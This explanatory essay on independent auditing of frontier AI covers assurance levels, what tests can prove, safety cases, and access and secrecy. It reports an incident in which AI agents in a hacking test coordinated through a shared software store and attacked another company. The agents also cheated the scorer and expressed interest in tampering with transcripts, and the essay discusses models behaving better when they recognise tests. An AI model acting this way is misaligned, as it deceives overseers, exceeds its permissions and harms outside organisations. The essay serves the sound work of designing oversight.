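An assessor with only public access could have tested every OpenAI product thoroughly and still missed the model that did most of the damage. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines the most visible system and overlooks a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

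They also warn that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. METR found that the agents together reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Testing one agent at a time, even with full access to the model, would therefore have understated the danger.

Transcripts show what agents did in one situation. To find out whether they would have attacked a hospital, or stopped if the instructions had been clearer, an assessor has to change the situation and run the main model again. OpenAI had good reason to lock down a model that had just attacked another company, but doing so prevented such experiments during METR's visit.

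### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence people can place in the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
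| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of models, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
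| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor can draw broader conclusions at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor can say that a three-week test of one system found no sign of a particular danger. At AAL-2, the auditor can confirm that the company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

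They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier systems and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought quick investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor, which would remove the conflict of interest seen in platform audits.

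METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. METR had raw records and interviews of the kind AAL-2 requires, but its investigation lasted days instead of months and covered one incident instead of the company's general practices. It therefore provides strong evidence about that incident but little about the rest of the company. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction.

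The cost estimates may be too low. METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days, which is within the estimated cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Auditors who need AI to read logs on that scale will have similar costs. Even so, the lower estimate for an AAL-2 audit is about equal to Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, so a large developer could easily afford the audit.

### What a test result can prove

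A test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If an agent breaks into a realistic test system, and does so again in a second run, the model has the ability. If the agent fails, the model may lack the ability, or the agent may have had poor instructions, too little time, the wrong tools or no other agents to work with.

For this reason, careful auditors qualify their negative findings. In the example Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, the auditor reports only that, in a three-week test through an ordinary programming interface, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The system might still help occasionally, help with familiar attacks, or do much better after an expert has spent two months working on the instructions. A press release that shortened this to "the model cannot assist with cyberattacks" would claim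 far more than the auditor found.

High scores can mislead too. An ExploitGym agent could have submitted the right answer without exploiting the specified flaw, and the scorer would have accepted it. The impossible tasks help detect this. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, an honest agent can't score more than 65%, so a score of 80% would be evidence of cheating. An assessor who sees only the score might report that the agent is impressive at hacking, while one who reads the transcripts would find that it is good at cheating the test, which is more worrying.

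### When a model recognises a test

A test is also a poor guide to ordinary behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested. The ExploitGym agents knew they were being evaluated, and their beliefs about the scorer influenced much of what they did. METR found that at least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

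These figures measure behaviour during a test that the agents recognised. An assessor needs to compare that with what the same models do when nobody is scoring them, which the figures don't show.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and always follows the rule in those. Testers would then see violations in only 1% of their tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%.

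Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat the scorer, and a model with no scorer to cheat might give up. But people often give AI agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, so something like the July incident could also happen outside a test.

Assessors can compare test results with records of real use, where the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. This requires access to internal logs, which contain customers' private data. At AAL-2, auditors would also use their partial access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests where the company can't observe them, so that it can't train its next model on the test questions.

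### A safety case in four lines

Companies can combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write them. A very short one for a hacking test like OpenAI's might read:

1. Claim: testing this unreleased model poses an acceptable risk to other organisations.
2. Argument: an agent can't reach the internet or get help from other agents, so it can damage only its own test environment.
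3. Evidence: specialists spent two weeks trying to get out of the test environment and failed.
4. Assumption: agents can't use the shared software store to send messages to one another or to the outside world.

The assumption in line 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The specialists' failure in line 3 is less reassuring if they tested a single environment by itself, because they would not have checked whether two agents could communicate. In July, the agents communicated through this kind of store, which its makers had not designed to keep users' activity separate.

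The format is useful because it states the assumption explicitly, so a reader can question it. An assessor could have tested line 4 in an afternoon by trying to pass a message from one environment to another. Without the written argument, they might have spent another week repeating the tests in line 3.

A long safety case can be weaker than it looks. If an argument needs three independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, all three will hold only about 86% of the time (0.95³). At AAL-2, auditors would check most or all of the company's safety case, and at AAL-3 they would directly verify every important part of it.

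### What makes an outside assessment useful

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has described eight factors it considers necessary for outside assessment to work. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva also warn that a badly designed system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's hiring audits as a requirement too narrow to change much.

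METR's investigation avoided only some of these problems. It examined a serious real event instead of an easy benchmark. But OpenAI excluded training and safeguards, two likely sources of the risk, from the scope, and could still cite the investigation as proof of openness.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies. They want companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let those organisations publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access.

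METR met the condition on disclosing terms and took no payment that depended on its findings. OpenAI could remove information, so METR did not have full editorial control. A second, separately funded team with different expertise, such as computer security, could have examined the safeguards while METR studied the agents. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's own investigation.

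*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes making such access permanent. Independent evaluators would have access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do. They would first assess how the company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The heads of several frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments.

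Permanent access would have been much more useful in the July incident than pre-release testing, including the government testing that companies now accept, because the main model was never going to be released. An evaluator already inside OpenAI in May might have seen the first improvised message boards two months before the attack, but someone would still have had to act on the warning. Bogen has since argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The route for urgent concerns is therefore essential to GovAI's proposal, and it should lead to someone outside the company if managers ignore a serious warning.

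### Secrets and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A careless assessor could let a model's weights leak, and a rival could learn a lot from training records. BSA (2024), a software industry association, argues that internal assessments cost small companies less and keep trade secrets away from outsiders whose security may be poor. The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessments mainly as a supplement to its members' own assessments of capabilities and safeguards, to be used where appropriate.

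The concern about poor security is strongest when data leaves the building, and most of the proposed arrangements keep it there:

- Assessors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers that the company supplies, as METR's team did when it worked at OpenAI.
- A small "clean team" reads the most sensitive material and passes only its conclusions to colleagues. Companies already do this when they negotiate mergers.
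- Different assessors see different parts of the company, so no single leak exposes everything.
- Special hardware lets an assessor test a model without copying it, and without showing the company the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Contracts can add penalties for leaks. Some limits on access come from the law rather than the company. Privacy rules restrict access to certain data, and export controls may prevent foreign assessors from seeing some information.

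These measures protect secrets during an assessment but don't determine what the assessor may publish afterwards. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what METR could quote and withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Some of that context may have been commercially valuable, but it also concerned the question outsiders most wanted answered. A fair compromise would be to let a regulator or independent mediator read the unredacted report and decide whether each deletion protects a real secret.

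Companies will sometimes refuse access altogether. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without a good reason. An auditor denied the training records would then report the refusal and treat the company's claims about training as doubtful. This would give companies a reason to negotiate secure access, because they could no longer refuse and still get a clean report.
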